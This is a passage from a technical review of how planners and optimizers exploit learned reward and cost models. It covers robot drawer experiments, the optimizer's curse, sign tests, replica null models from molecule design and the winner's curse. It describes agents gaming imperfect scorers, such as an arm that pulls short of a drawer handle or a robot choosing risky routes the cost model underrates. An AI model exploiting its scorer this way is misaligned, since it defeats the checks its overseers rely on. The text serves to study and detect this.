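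The problem seems to come from the 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs from that ordering made no difference, but when they dropped the 55 tied pairs, the drawer never opened. The planner evidently needed the order of the close pairs, which are also the hardest for people to judge. In a recorded episode, the arm pulls about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it. A scorer trained only on obvious differences may give that a similar score to opening the drawer.

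Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal behaviour either. A scorer that used camera images was trained on the same 500 synthetic labels as the ordinary scorer, and their held-out accuracies were 0.87 and 0.88. Hard search against the camera-image scorer opened the drawer in 1 run of 10.

Search sometimes helps. On the window task, it raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels.

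### Ranking the proposals

To find out why they could not detect the problem from held-out accuracy, Bakshi and Bose followed the cloned policy through its episodes and scored the planner's 256 proposals with both the learned scorer and the true reward. They computed ρ, the correlation between the two scores. For the drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels and a held-out accuracy of 0.88, ρ was 0.07. The Hopper scorer's scores for single steps had a correlation of just 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but on the proposals ρ was 0.66.

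A likely reason is that the two tests use different comparisons. The labelled drawer data mix clean runs with very noisy ones, so many pairs are easy to order. The proposals are variations on one plan from one state, and they may differ in ways the labels didn't cover.

Leaving the training data doesn't by itself show that the agent is exploiting the cost model. On the window task, most states lay outside the data even without search, and search still helped. Errors outside the data can also make an agent too cautious as well as too bold. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, a network that had learned its safety margin on only half of the workspace made the planner too cautious to reach a goal in the other half.

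### Why the correlation sets the first effect of search

Write J for the true return of a proposal, Ĵ for its learned score and η for 1/τ, so that a small η means gentle search. When η is small, exp(ηĴ) is close to 1 + ηĴ. After rescaling so that the weights average 1, each proposal has the weight

w ≈ 1 + η(Ĵ − average Ĵ)

The weighted average of the true returns then exceeds the plain average by

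average of (w − 1)J ≈ η Cov(J, Ĵ) = η ρ σ_J σ_Ĵ

where σ_J and σ_Ĵ are the standard deviations of the true and learned returns across the proposals. The KL distance from equal weights is about η²σ_Ĵ²/2. Its square root, d, is therefore ησ_Ĵ/√2, and substituting for η gives

true gain ≈ √2 ρ σ_J d

For a given set of proposals and a given distance, only ρ depends on the scorer. A scorer with ρ = 0.07 yields 7% of the gain that a perfect scorer would yield from the same small move, and a scorer with a negative ρ does harm even with a small move. In the probe, the predicted slope was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings.

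For a planner that favours low predicted cost, the sign changes, and true cost falls by √2 ρ σ_C d, where σ_C is the standard deviation of true cost. In the worked example, true cost and error have equal variance, ρ is 0.71 and σ_C is 1, so true cost should fall by 1.0 per unit of d. With best-of-n, a slightly less efficient way to search, it fell by 0.92 to 0.95 per unit.

A positive slope is not enough to make the search worthwhile. On most of the tasks, the noise that the planner adds to create its proposals lowers true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection has to recover this loss before the planner can match the cloned policy. On the window task, the noise lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0, which explains why search helped there.

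Results on single plans also may not carry over to whole episodes. With 500 labels, the true return on the drawer fell from the gentlest search onwards, even though ρ was slightly positive. Bakshi and Bose had measured ρ at states on the cloned policy's path, which a searching planner leaves. At the states that hard search visited, the scorers ranked proposals less accurately in every setting with exploitation except HalfCheetah. Operators should therefore also collect proposals along the searching agent's own episodes.

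### Ranking the favourites

As the planner searches harder, the weights shift towards the proposals with the best scores. Bakshi and Bose prove that the expected true return keeps rising exactly as long as learned and true return are positively correlated under the current weights. Further improvement therefore depends on the ranking among the planner's top-scoring proposals, which can be very different from the ranking among all proposals.

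In the worked example, the rare blind spot barely lowers ρ from 0.71 over all candidates. Among the 1% of candidates with the lowest predicted cost, the correlation is about +0.30 with noise alone and −0.82 with the blind spot. The drop from 0.71 to 0.30 is harmless, because any correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. A clearly negative value means that, within this group, candidates with lower predicted costs tend to be more dangerous.

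An audit can therefore use the cost model to score 10,000 proposals, which takes very little compute, and have reviewers judge only the 100 with the lowest predicted cost. In the example, about ten of those 100 would come from the blind spot.

Reviewers often find it easier to say which of two plans is safer than to give each a number. If c is the share of pairs that the model orders as the reviewers do, and the scores are jointly normal, then

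ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

By this formula, a ρ of 0.07 means the scorer orders about 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, and a ρ of 0.66 means 73%. An accuracy of 88% on pairs of proposals would imply a ρ of 0.93. Bakshi and Bose used 100 pairs, which is enough to tell a good scorer from a useless one but too few to estimate ρ precisely. If the scorer orders 52 of the 100 pairs correctly, the 95% range for ρ is about −0.24 to +0.36.

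It also matters who judges the pairs. When Bakshi and Bose each compared 100 pairs of proposals, both called about 70% ties. Only the clearest pairs remained, so the estimate of the scorer's accuracy was too high. A planner whose search strength depended on this estimate opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs when the judge had also labelled the training data. With the other person as judge, it hardly searched and succeeded in all 10. Correcting for the share of ties also raised the first judge's result to 10 of 10. The warehouse operators should count the ties and give the pairs to reviewers who did not label the training clips.

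The proposals have to come from the optimizer that the operators intend to use. Bakshi and Bose also tried a planner that repeatedly moves its proposals towards the best-scoring ones. It was the strongest optimizer with the perfect scorer, but with the learned one it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the optimizer with a learned safety barrier, which estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. A planner that improved one plan by following the model's gradients was much less safe when it started from its own previous plan than when it started from one found by a small random search.

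### Reward models with similar accuracy

Research on language models had already cast doubt on accuracy as a predictor of results under optimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins for it, which gave 90 pairs. Models with higher accuracy tended to produce better results under optimization, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But models of similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

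This bears on the choice between noise and blind spots, because under normally distributed, independent noise, accuracy would settle the matter. Wen and colleagues write the relation between accuracy and overoptimization as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple form. With such noise, ρ² equals the shrinkage fraction k, so the formula for pairs gives

k = sin²(π(c − ½))

An accuracy of 75% implies a k of one half, so true cost should fall half as fast as predicted cost. Operators can measure c on random pairs of proposals, compute k, and compare it with what happens when the agent searches. If true cost falls much more slowly than k implies, or rises, simple noise is not the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison with best-of-n and found outliers. Under heavy search, one choice of true reward hardly declined, while another declined with nearly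 every stand-in reward, even though the stand-ins were similarly accurate in both cases. They suspect other forms of Goodhart's law in the second case.

One of their results counts against testing on the agent's own outputs. For best-of-n, accuracy measured only on responses from the model they were about to optimize predicted the outcome less well than accuracy on the standard test set (0.64 against 0.75). For reinforcement learning, it predicted the outcome slightly better (0.65 against 0.61). However, their reward models differed only in the share of randomly reversed labels, so a worse model was probably worse everywhere, and almost any test set could reveal it. The responses also came from the model before optimization. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative comparisons were between good and middling responses for reinforcement learning,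 which optimized harder, and between middling and poor ones for best-of-n. This fits Bakshi and Bose's proof that the result of a harder search depends on how the top candidates are ranked.

Wen and colleagues also found that, at least for small test sets, using several responses to each prompt makes a better test than using more prompts with two responses each. For a robot, this suggests judging several proposals from the same state.

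Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises it tenfold. The same model can give well-separated scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. Training against a cost model that scores all the robot's usual routes between 0.10 and 0.11 could therefore leave true cost almost unchanged for a long time, even if the model ranks every route correctly. This would resemble a blind spot in a training curve, but the proposals' scores would distinguish the two.

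### The sign test

Bakshi and Bose propose a way to tell two kinds of exploitation apart. After each episode, they apply the learned scorer to what the robot actually did, and they compare this estimate between gentle and hard search. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the estimate rose sharply under harder search while the true return fell. They interpret this as the planner finding states that the scorer overrates, an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. In one such run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace outside the data. On the plate task, and on the drawer task with human labels, the estimate and the true return both fell. They interpret this as the optimizer's curse, in which the planner picks plans that look good when it chooses them but no longer look good when it plans again at the next step.

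For costs, a lower estimate is better, so the signs reverse. If harder search lowers the cost model's estimate for the executed episode while the true cost rises, this suggests a region where the model underestimates cost. If both rise, this suggests the optimizer's curse.

Bakshi and Bose describe the two patterns as "our reading, not proven mechanisms", and the second is open to doubt. With a fixed scorer and the simulator's true dynamics, the estimate would have come out exactly as planned if the robot had carried out its chosen plan to the end. The estimate can worsen only because the robot departs from that plan. Suppose the warehouse robot always picks a plan in which it drives on for two seconds and then makes a wide detour around a worker. If it chooses a new plan of this kind after every step, it never makes the detour. This is a failure of planning over a short horizon, and noise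 in the scores may have little to do with it.

Bakshi and Bose split each episode's result into the gain from selecting among proposals, the loss from added noise, the effect of averaging plans, and the effect of events beyond the planner's 20-step horizon. On the drawer task, the loss came from selection itself, which contributed a total of −151 per episode with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 with the perfect scorer. On the plate task, selection produced a small gain, and the loss came from events beyond the horizon.

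An agent that makes a single choice cannot produce the second pattern, because the predicted cost of its choice falls as it searches harder, whatever the cause. The sign test also doesn't work directly on a constrained agent if training holds its predicted cost at the limit. To apply the test to such an agent, operators should fix the multiplier and compare the whole score (reward minus the multiplier times predicted cost) with the same score computed from the true cost.

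### What a successful remedy reveals

The remedies that Bakshi and Bose tried provide a second source of evidence. The first was a cautious ensemble, which rates each plan by the five scorers' mean score minus one standard deviation and so penalizes plans on which the scorers disagree. The next table shows the true return under hard search.

| Remedy | Drawer, 500 synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, 500 synthetic |
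|---|---|---|---|
| None | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |
| Search strength set from 100 ranked pairs | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) | 959 (50 of 50) |

The penalty restored performance on the drawer task with synthetic labels but did almost nothing in the two settings with the other sign pattern, where only gentler search helped. Bakshi and Bose see this as support for their reading that the scorers disagree when the planner reaches overrated states, which lets the penalty detect them, but agree when the planner exploits noise.

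This is nearly backwards under the definitions used for cost models. Noise changes with retraining, so it should make separately trained scorers disagree. The penalty's success shows that the scorers disagreed about the states the planner reached, as the two classifiers did about the mezzanine. Its failure shows only that they agreed, and a defect in their shared labels would also make them agree.

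The human labels look like a case of such a defect. The drawer stayed shut in every run with all five scorers. A second person's labels did not help, but ordering the tied pairs correctly did. The sign test attributes this error to the optimizer's curse, but it looks like a blind spot because it persists across scorers, the planner finds it every time, and it can be traced to a missing kind of comparison. The effect of adding labels raises the same doubt about the plate's diagnosis. Using 2,000 labels instead of 500 should have reduced the noise, but hard search still cut the true return from 977 to 319. On the drawer, where the sign test had pointed to an overrated region, the additional labels made search safe. Extra labels of the same kind also cover more situations, so this result does not show that the drawer's error was noise, but neither task behaved as the sign test's diagnosis would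 suggest.

The best result in the last row of the table comes from a rule that limits how far the planner can move. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ across the proposals, the true gain is at least the predicted gain minus σs, where s is the standard deviation of the weights w. The rule chooses the weights that maximize this lower bound, taking σ from the 100 ranked pairs. Hard search puts all the weight on one of 256 proposals, which makes s about 16. The best of 256 normally distributed scores is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation ρ would have to be above 0.98 to rule out a loss in the worst case.

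With human labels, the rule resulted in no search, so its return of 852 is the return without search. Its success doesn't identify a cause, because less search reduces the harm from any error in the scorer, whether noise, a blind spot or something in between.

Bakshi and Bose found that labels from the planner's own behaviour were more informative than ordinary labels when the total was held at 500. They trained a scorer on 250 drawer pairs, let the planner search against it, and had the artificial labeller judge 250 pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search reached 834 with this mixture, against 504 with 500 ordinary pairs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the result to 975, above the cloned policy and level with 2,000 ordinary labels. Moving half of the labels should have made little difference if the errors had been noise of equal size everywhere, so the errors must have been larger,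 or more one-sided, where the planner went. The result cannot distinguish a blind spot from a region where scarce data make the scores noisy, and Bakshi and Bose tested it only on the drawer.

### When the score is a safety limit

The level of a cost model's scores, which ρ does not measure, may also matter, depending on how the multiplier is set. In the system of Shmueli and Shperberg, the multiplier follows measured cost, and the training step standardizes the predicted differences between actions, so a cost model whose predictions are all too low by the same factor leads to the same behaviour. In that system, the correlation on the proposals tells operators most of what they need to know. If the multiplier follows predicted cost instead, predictions that are too low can change the agent's behaviour. In their StarCraft battle, a multiplier set this way settled at 0.22, compared with 0.54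 when it followed measured cost, and the average cost was 2.49 compared with 2.05, although with three runs each the difference is uncertain.

Reward also enters the calculation. If a constrained agent gives plans weights according to R − λĈ, where R is reward, Ĉ is predicted cost and λ is again the multiplier, the same derivation gives the first effect of search on true cost C:

change in C ≈ η [Cov(C, R) − λ Cov(C, Ĉ)]

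True cost falls only if the second term is larger. Suppose that, across the robot's proposals, reward and predicted cost both have a standard deviation of 1, true cost has a correlation of 0.4 with reward, and ρ is 0.7. Gentle search then raises true cost if the multiplier is below 0.57 and lowers it if above. So a rise in true cost may be due to a low multiplier rather than a bad cost model.

The gap has a similar formula. With e for the model's error, C − Ĉ,

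change in gap ≈ η [Cov(e, R) − λ Cov(e, Ĉ)]

The second term contains the optimizer's curse, which noise alone produces. The first term is zero if the noise is independent of reward and true cost, even when riskier plans earn more reward. It is positive when the plans whose cost the model underestimates also tend to earn more reward, as with the low-shelf route. Operators can estimate the first term by auditing the costs of a random sample of proposals. Restricting the sample to plans that pass the limit would bias the estimate, because among those plans, high reward goes with underestimated cost whenever riskier plans earn more reward. A very rare blind spot will hardly affect the first term, for the same reason that it hardly affects ρ.

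Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how well a learned constraint holds for the decisions an optimizer selects. Their optimizers chose settings for two simulated chemical plants and a water network. A common safeguard is to measure the model's errors on random inputs and add a margin large enough to cover 90% of them. The margin covered the error on about 90% of random inputs, but on as few as 17% of the decisions the optimizer returned. On the water network, 50.7% of the returned decisions broke the true constraint without the margin and 48.5% with it.

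Such a margin can fail completely even in a simple case. Suppose the true cost is u + v, with u and v between 0 and 1, the limit is 1, and the cost model ignores u and predicts v. A margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random points. An agent rewarded for high v will choose v = 0.1, the highest value the margin allows. If low u also earns reward, the agent stays within the limit, but if high u does, it reaches a true cost of 1.1. With the same model and margin, whether the agent always or never violates the limit therefore depends only on its reward.

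Decisions near a limit are more likely to break it by accident, so Thind and colleagues compared the optimizer's decisions with random inputs equally close to the learned limit. In almost every run, the margin covered a smaller share of the optimizer's decisions than of the random inputs, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Most of the failure therefore came from the optimizer's choices rather than from a model that was weak everywhere near its limit. The warehouse operators can likewise compare the robot's chosen routes with random routes of equal predicted cost. A difference shows that selection matters, but it does not separate noise from a blind spot, because an agent that benefits from risk will also pick routes that passed by luck.

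Noise in a limit can also make an agent more cautious, as it did in the experiments on prioritized constraints. One probable reason is that the planner judged each plan by its worst step. If eight steps are equally safe and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the one that looks worst will appear, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations worse than it is. This overestimate of cost can outweigh the underestimate that comes from selecting among plans.

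Thind and colleagues recommend checking whether a limit holds by testing the agent's decisions directly. They freeze the model, the margin and the optimizer, draw 300 new tasks, and count how many of the resulting decisions break the true constraint. If at most 19 do, they certify that the risk of a violation is below 12%. The cutoff of 19 accounts for testing 40 margins at once. On fresh tasks, all 22 certified margins that they checked had violation rates of 5% or less, and all 8 rejected ones had rates above 12%. The certificate holds only for the same optimizer and mix of tasks, so the robot would need another 300 tests if it were given a stronger planner or a new range of orders.

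## Comparing scores with independently trained replicas

To test a cost model on the agent's proposals, reviewers have to judge them, and they have to make new judgements whenever the agent changes. A replica can rescore any number of states with almost no extra effort. If the installed model gave a state a low score because of an accident of training, a replica should usually give it a higher one. But two imperfect models also disagree about extreme cases that no agent has searched for, so operators need to know how much disagreement to expect without exploitation. Two groups of researchers in computer-aided drug design reached opposite conclusions about this from the same experiment.

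### One score to guide the search and two to check it

The experiment comes from *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz and colleagues, 2019). *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes and reproduces the experiment but disputes its interpretation. In this kind of molecule design, a program proposes molecules, a classifier scores how likely each one is to be active against a chosen protein, and the program moves towards molecules with higher scores. A high score therefore corresponds to a low predicted cost.

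Renz and colleagues took three public datasets, one for each of the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. They split each dataset at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and trained three classifiers:

- The optimized classifier learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

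All three were random forests (collections of decision trees), and the score was the share of trees that classified the molecule as active. The optimized classifier and the model control were trained on the same data, so any difference between their scores comes from random choices during training. The difference between the optimized classifier and the data control also includes the effect of training on different molecules. The drop from the model control's score to the data control's therefore shows how much the choice of training molecules matters. Neither control measures whether a molecule is really active.

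The researchers ran three search programs against the optimized classifier. One recombined parts of molecules, another wrote molecules as strings of text, and the third moved a swarm of points through a learned map of molecules. The optimized score climbed throughout, while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. The generated molecules resembled those in the first half of the data more than those in the second. Renz and colleagues inferred that the search was exploiting biases specific to one model and one set of data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

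Regression to the mean alone would make the control scores lag behind the optimized score. If a replica's errors are independent of the installed model's and average zero, the replica's average score for the selected candidates equals their average true value. Under simple normal noise, that value lags behind the optimized score but does not fall, so the falling control scores are harder to attribute to noise than the lagging ones.

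### Disagreement before the search

Langevin and colleagues objected that attributing a large difference between the scores to the search rests on the untested assumption that the classifiers agree about high-scoring molecules that no search has produced. Classifiers with similar overall accuracy may still disagree about such molecules. The researchers therefore set aside a tenth of the molecules in each dataset before training and scored them with all three classifiers.

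The classifiers already disagreed on all three datasets. The average difference between the optimized score and the data-control score grew with the optimized score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest optimized scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules like these would have produced a wide gap between the two scores without exploiting anything new.

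To find out whether this could explain the whole gap, Langevin and colleagues built a null model, a prediction of what the control scores would be if the search had not changed how they relate to the optimized score. They divided the range of optimized scores into 25 equal bands and recorded the control scores of the held-out molecules in each band. At each step of a search, they took the optimized scores of the molecules it had generated. For each of these scores, they drew ten control scores from the held-out distribution for the same band. In symbols, with S for the optimized score and C for a control score,

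expected distribution of C at step t = Σ P(C | S in band) × Pₜ(S in band)

where the sum runs over the bands and Pₜ is the distribution of optimized scores at step t. The range that holds 95% of the drawn scores is the tolerance interval.

This method allows for selection without any assumption about the shape of the errors. If a search picks candidates only by their optimized score, then

P(C | S, picked) = P(C | S)

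because, once S is known, being picked says nothing more about C. Ordinary selection moves the agent to more extreme values of S but leaves the distribution of C at each value unchanged. A search that reaches new kinds of molecules can change that distribution.

Neither control's observed scores ever fell below the interval. Langevin and colleagues also examined the resemblance to the first half of the data. For EGFR and DRD2, the top-scoring 5% of held-out molecules already strongly resembled that half, so the search may not have caused the resemblance.

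### Repeating the search with better-matched classifiers

Langevin and colleagues then asked whether the gap would appear when the classifiers agreed from the start. The first new task used 173 related molecules tested against another protein, ALDH1. They formed 64 pairs of similar molecules, split each pair between the two halves of the data, and held out the other 45 molecules. The second task reused the JAK2 data with forests of 200 trees instead of 100. Each leaf of a tree also had to contain at least three training molecules instead of one, which stops a single odd molecule from determining how the tree votes.

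In both tasks, the three scores were now close on held-out molecules. When the same three programs searched against the optimized classifier, the control scores rose with that classifier's score and showed no major difference from it.

This is good evidence that a classifier's instability causes much of the gap, but the repeats changed more than the classifiers. The original searches started from randomly selected molecules in a large chemical database, while the repeats started from the held-out molecules, which Langevin and colleagues recommend because starting elsewhere builds in a shift away from the training data. The results do not show which change mattered more. Pairing similar molecules also makes the two halves of the ALDH1 data nearly interchangeable, so the data control is less independent than in the original design and more likely to make the same mistakes as the optimized classifier.

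In both repeats, the program that writes molecules as text still generated some that looked nothing like drugs, including long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds in the ALDH1 task. Agreement among the classifiers did not expose this problem, because comparing replicas cannot reveal errors they all share.

### How much the test could have detected

In their discussion, Langevin and colleagues write that the gap does not come from exploiting biases specific to the optimized model. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that their results do not prove the absence of exploitation and that search programs may still exploit such biases. The test supports only the more cautious claim, because it would have missed a good deal of exploitation.

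One reason is that the interval describes individual scores, while the curves plotted against it show averages over all the molecules in a run. The average of 100 independent scores varies a tenth as much as a single score. The molecules in one run are related, so their average varies more than that, but still much less than individual scores. A run's average control score could therefore be far lower than the null model predicts and still fall inside the interval.

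The held-out sets were also small. The EGFR dataset had 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so a tenth of it is about 84 molecules, about 4 of them active. To smooth the estimates, Langevin and colleagues enlarged each held-out set tenfold with close variants of its molecules, changing the groups attached to a ring in each one. This puts more molecules in each band, but a molecule and its variants are not independent examples of how the classifiers disagree.

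The search may also reach scores that no held-out molecule has. With the standard forest settings, each tree learns from a random resample that contains about 63% of the training molecules, and it grows until it classifies those correctly. An active molecule from the training half therefore scores at least about 0.63, higher than any held-out EGFR molecule. A search that approaches a known active molecule will leave the range of scores covered by the null model. Such a molecule would have a low data-control score despite being active, so the control classifier can be the one that is wrong.

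The original gap is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, and the reply is weak evidence against it. The reply does establish that a gap between an optimized score and a control score means little until someone has measured the same gap without a search.

### A version for a cost classifier

The warehouse operators can use the same test with the signs reversed. If the installed classifier is A, they train B on the same clips as A with a different seed, and C on an equal number of different clips from the same source. Splitting the existing labels between A and C would weaken A, which is a serious drawback when labels are scarce. It is better to keep A as it is and label new clips for C, as long as they come from the same period and parts of the warehouse as A's.

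They also need held-out clips that neither classifier has trained on. Langevin and colleagues point out that these clips need no labels, because the null model compares the two classifiers' scores with each other. The operators can therefore use thousands of hours of unlabelled video from when they collected the training clips.

Suppose they take one state that A scores below 0.10 from each of 100 episodes of the trained robot. The table gives invented figures for these states and for held-out clips in the same bands.

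| Score from A | Average score from C, held-out clips | Standard deviation of C's scores | Share of the robot's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 70% |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 20% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 10% |

If the search has changed nothing, C's average score for the robot's states should be about

0.7 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.073

The standard error of an average over 100 independent states is about 0.005, so the 95% interval runs from 0.062 to 0.084. An observed average of 0.080 lies inside it. A's own average for these states is only about 0.02, so C scores them as four times as dangerous as A does, but this gap is no larger than on clips that no agent selected. An observed average of 0.150 lies far outside the interval, which indicates that the robot has been led to states where A's score is unusually low compared with C's.

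The choice of interval greatly affects what the test can detect. With these figures, 95% of individual scores might lie between 0.01 and 0.22. An average of 0.150 would look normal against that wider range, and C's average would have to triple before the test flagged it. With the interval for the average, the test can detect a rise of about 0.015 four times out of five. If C gives the states in one of A's blind spots an average score of 0.6, the test would detect the robot's visits once they took up about 3% of its time.

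When the average is too high, the operators can use B to help find the cause. If B's scores are also higher than its own null model predicts, the low scores came at least partly from A's random seed, and averaging several replicas should reduce the problem. If B agrees with A and only C differs, the low scores come from A's clips, and the operators can fix this by collecting more labels where the disagreement is largest. They should also check whether the excess comes from a few places. Many small disagreements across the whole floor suggest noisy scores, whereas large disagreements in one aisle suggest a region that the robot has learned to exploit.

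An alarm can have causes other than the robot's optimization. Bakshi and Bose found that checks on held-out data did not predict how well a scorer ranked a planner's proposals. The relation between two replicas' scores may likewise change between held-out clips and proposals. To test for this, the operators can run the same procedure on states from the robot's starting policy. If C's average is already too high for those states, the robot's optimization did not cause the excess.

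The controls also have to be real replicas. *MEND* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes a run in which the score from an aesthetic model rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other evaluator's score collapsed. That is strong evidence of over-optimization, but the other evaluators were built differently and measured different things, such as how well an image matched its description. A drop in their scores can therefore mean that the generator exploited errors in the aesthetic model or that it sacrificed one goal for another.

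### Too few extreme scores

An agent that searches many candidates reaches scores that are rare in held-out data. On average, the best of n candidates lies in the top 1/(n + 1) of the distribution. If the held-out clips follow the same distribution as the candidates, it takes about 50n clips to get 50 as extreme as the agent's choice. For an agent that picks from 1,000 candidates, that is about 50,000 clips, which is feasible only because they need no labels.

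With fewer clips, the null model becomes less certain. If only five held-out clips fell in the lowest band of the example, the error in their average would be about 0.022, and the interval for the robot's states would widen to at least 0.04 to 0.11. An average of 0.10, which the full data would flag, would then pass. Merging the lowest bands provides more clips, but it hides the relevant disagreement if A and C differ most at the lowest scores. When no held-out clip scores as low as the robot's states do, the test can't assess those states, and the operators should report them separately and send them to reviewers.

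A result can also fall inside the interval when the agent is exploiting a blind spot. In the earlier worked example, one candidate in 1,000 lay in a blind spot with a predicted cost of −8. If held-out data contain the same blind spot at the same rate, nearly all held-out cases with a score near −8 come from it, so the null model already includes the replicas' scores for such cases. An agent that chooses only these cases would pass. The test can detect that a search has reached states unlike the held-out ones, but not that it has concentrated on errors the held-out data already contained. To detect that, the operators have to look at the control scores themselves or at true cost.

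### An agent that also seeks reward

The argument for the null model assumes that the search selects only on the classifier's score, as the molecule programs did. A constrained agent also selects for reward. If riskier plans earn more, the agent will prefer plans with a higher true cost among those with the same predicted cost. A replica will then score those plans higher than the null model predicts, even if the installed model has noise but no blind spots.

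The effect can be large. In the earlier example where reward follows true cost exactly, the plan chosen from 1,000 candidates had an average predicted cost of −1.35 and an average true cost of +1.22. Suppose the installed model and the replica have independent errors of the same size. Under the null model, the replica's score should average half of −1.35, or about −0.68. It actually averages +1.22, the same as the true cost, so an operator would wrongly conclude that the agent had found a blind spot.

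To correct for this, the operators can compare each of the robot's states with held-out states that have a similar score from A and earned a similar reward. In the example, this removes the false alarm because the true cost can be determined from the reward. In practice, matching on both divides the held-out clips among many more groups, so it may be better to fit a smooth curve that predicts C's score from A's score and the reward. The molecule experiments did not need this correction, so they don't test how well it works.

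### Counting false positives with a simulated assay

Control scores are a substitute for true values, which in drug design can be measured only by making and testing each molecule. In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) replaced the laboratory test with a simulator. They gave a neural network carefully chosen starting weights so that it returned a value for any molecule on several imaginary assays, and they treated those values as the truth. They then trained ordinary predictors on a small first sample and generated molecules that scored well on them. Finally, they selected the molecules whose predicted values met the target and looked up their true values.

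Even when the predictors had excellent accuracy by the usual measures, many of the selected molecules were false positives that passed the predictor but failed the simulated assay. Gendreau and colleagues tested logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and random forests, and ran searches with one goal and with two.

The searches with two goals are closer to constrained reinforcement learning. Often no known molecule meets every target at once, so the predictors have to extrapolate beyond their training data. A robot's cost model may also have to extrapolate when the robot looks for routes with unusually high reward and low predicted cost, because the labelled clips may contain few routes with both.

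A count of false positives does not by itself separate noise from exploitation, but with a simulator we can apply the null model to true costs instead of a replica's scores. Suppose that 10% of held-out states with a predicted cost near the robot's are actually unsafe. Ordinary selection would be enough to explain 12 unsafe states among 100 chosen by the robot, but not 40, unless the robot's preference for reward accounts for the difference. This test also counts errors that every replica would make, which a comparison between replicas misses.

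The result depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real task. Gendreau and colleagues built their simulator partly because earlier simulated assays had been too easy to predict. A warehouse simulator in which workers never crouch would produce no false positives among the low shelves.

### Why a second set of data does not guarantee a fair check

The data control is the most independent of the three scores, so it is tempting to use its average as an estimate of the agent's true cost. Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, answered both earlier molecule studies with a theoretical analysis of that idea. Write M for the installed model and M∞ for the model that the same training method would produce from unlimited data of the same kind. Averaged over the states the agent reaches,

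gap = (true cost − M∞) + (M∞ − M)

The first bracket is what they call misspecification bias, the error that more data of the same kind would not remove. The second comes from training on a limited sample and then using the same sample to guide the agent. Even an ideal data control, trained on unlimited new data, could measure only the second bracket.

To measure both parts, Kajino and colleagues simulated a search for molecules, using a large existing predictor as the truth. With 128 training molecules, the misspecification bias was about twice the other part, so a perfect data control would have missed about two thirds of the gap. From that size upwards, the other part shrank as the training set grew, as their theory predicts.

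A real-data control measures even the second bracket imperfectly, because developers use the held-out data to train another model, and the average of many models trained on small samples generally differs from the model trained on unlimited data. This error doesn't arise when they test an ordinary classifier, because they use the held-out data only to calculate an average, which is noisy in a small sample but unbiased. Kajino and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. The bias being measured shrinks at the same rate, so the error can be as large as the bias.

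Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* how a second model can confirm a benefit that does not exist. The winner's curse is another name for the optimizer's curse. They found 55 papers from the past decade in one management journal that used data to choose a policy and then reported how much it would help. In 53 of them, the reported benefit came from a predictive model, and four of those 53 trained the evaluating model on separate data.

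In the first example, a result improves steadily as a setting rises from 0 towards 1, then drops to zero just before the end. Suppose a robot becomes safer the wider it swings around a worker, until the last 1% of the range, where it hits the shelves. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data has a typical error of only 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the line is highest at the widest swing, so an optimizer chooses that setting, where the predicted safety is 0.995 and the true value is zero. With plenty of data, fitting to a different split produces the same line, so the data control makes the same prediction.

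Their second example works even when the model has the right form. In the warehouse version, suppose the cost of a trip rises by b for each unit of crowding in either the main corridor or the back corridor, so the choice between them makes no difference. Nearly all the clips come from the main corridor. The model has one coefficient for crowding in general and another for crowding in the main corridor, and the clips show only that the two add up to b. Most training methods include regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Given that sum, a penalty on the squares of the coefficients is smallest when each is b/2.

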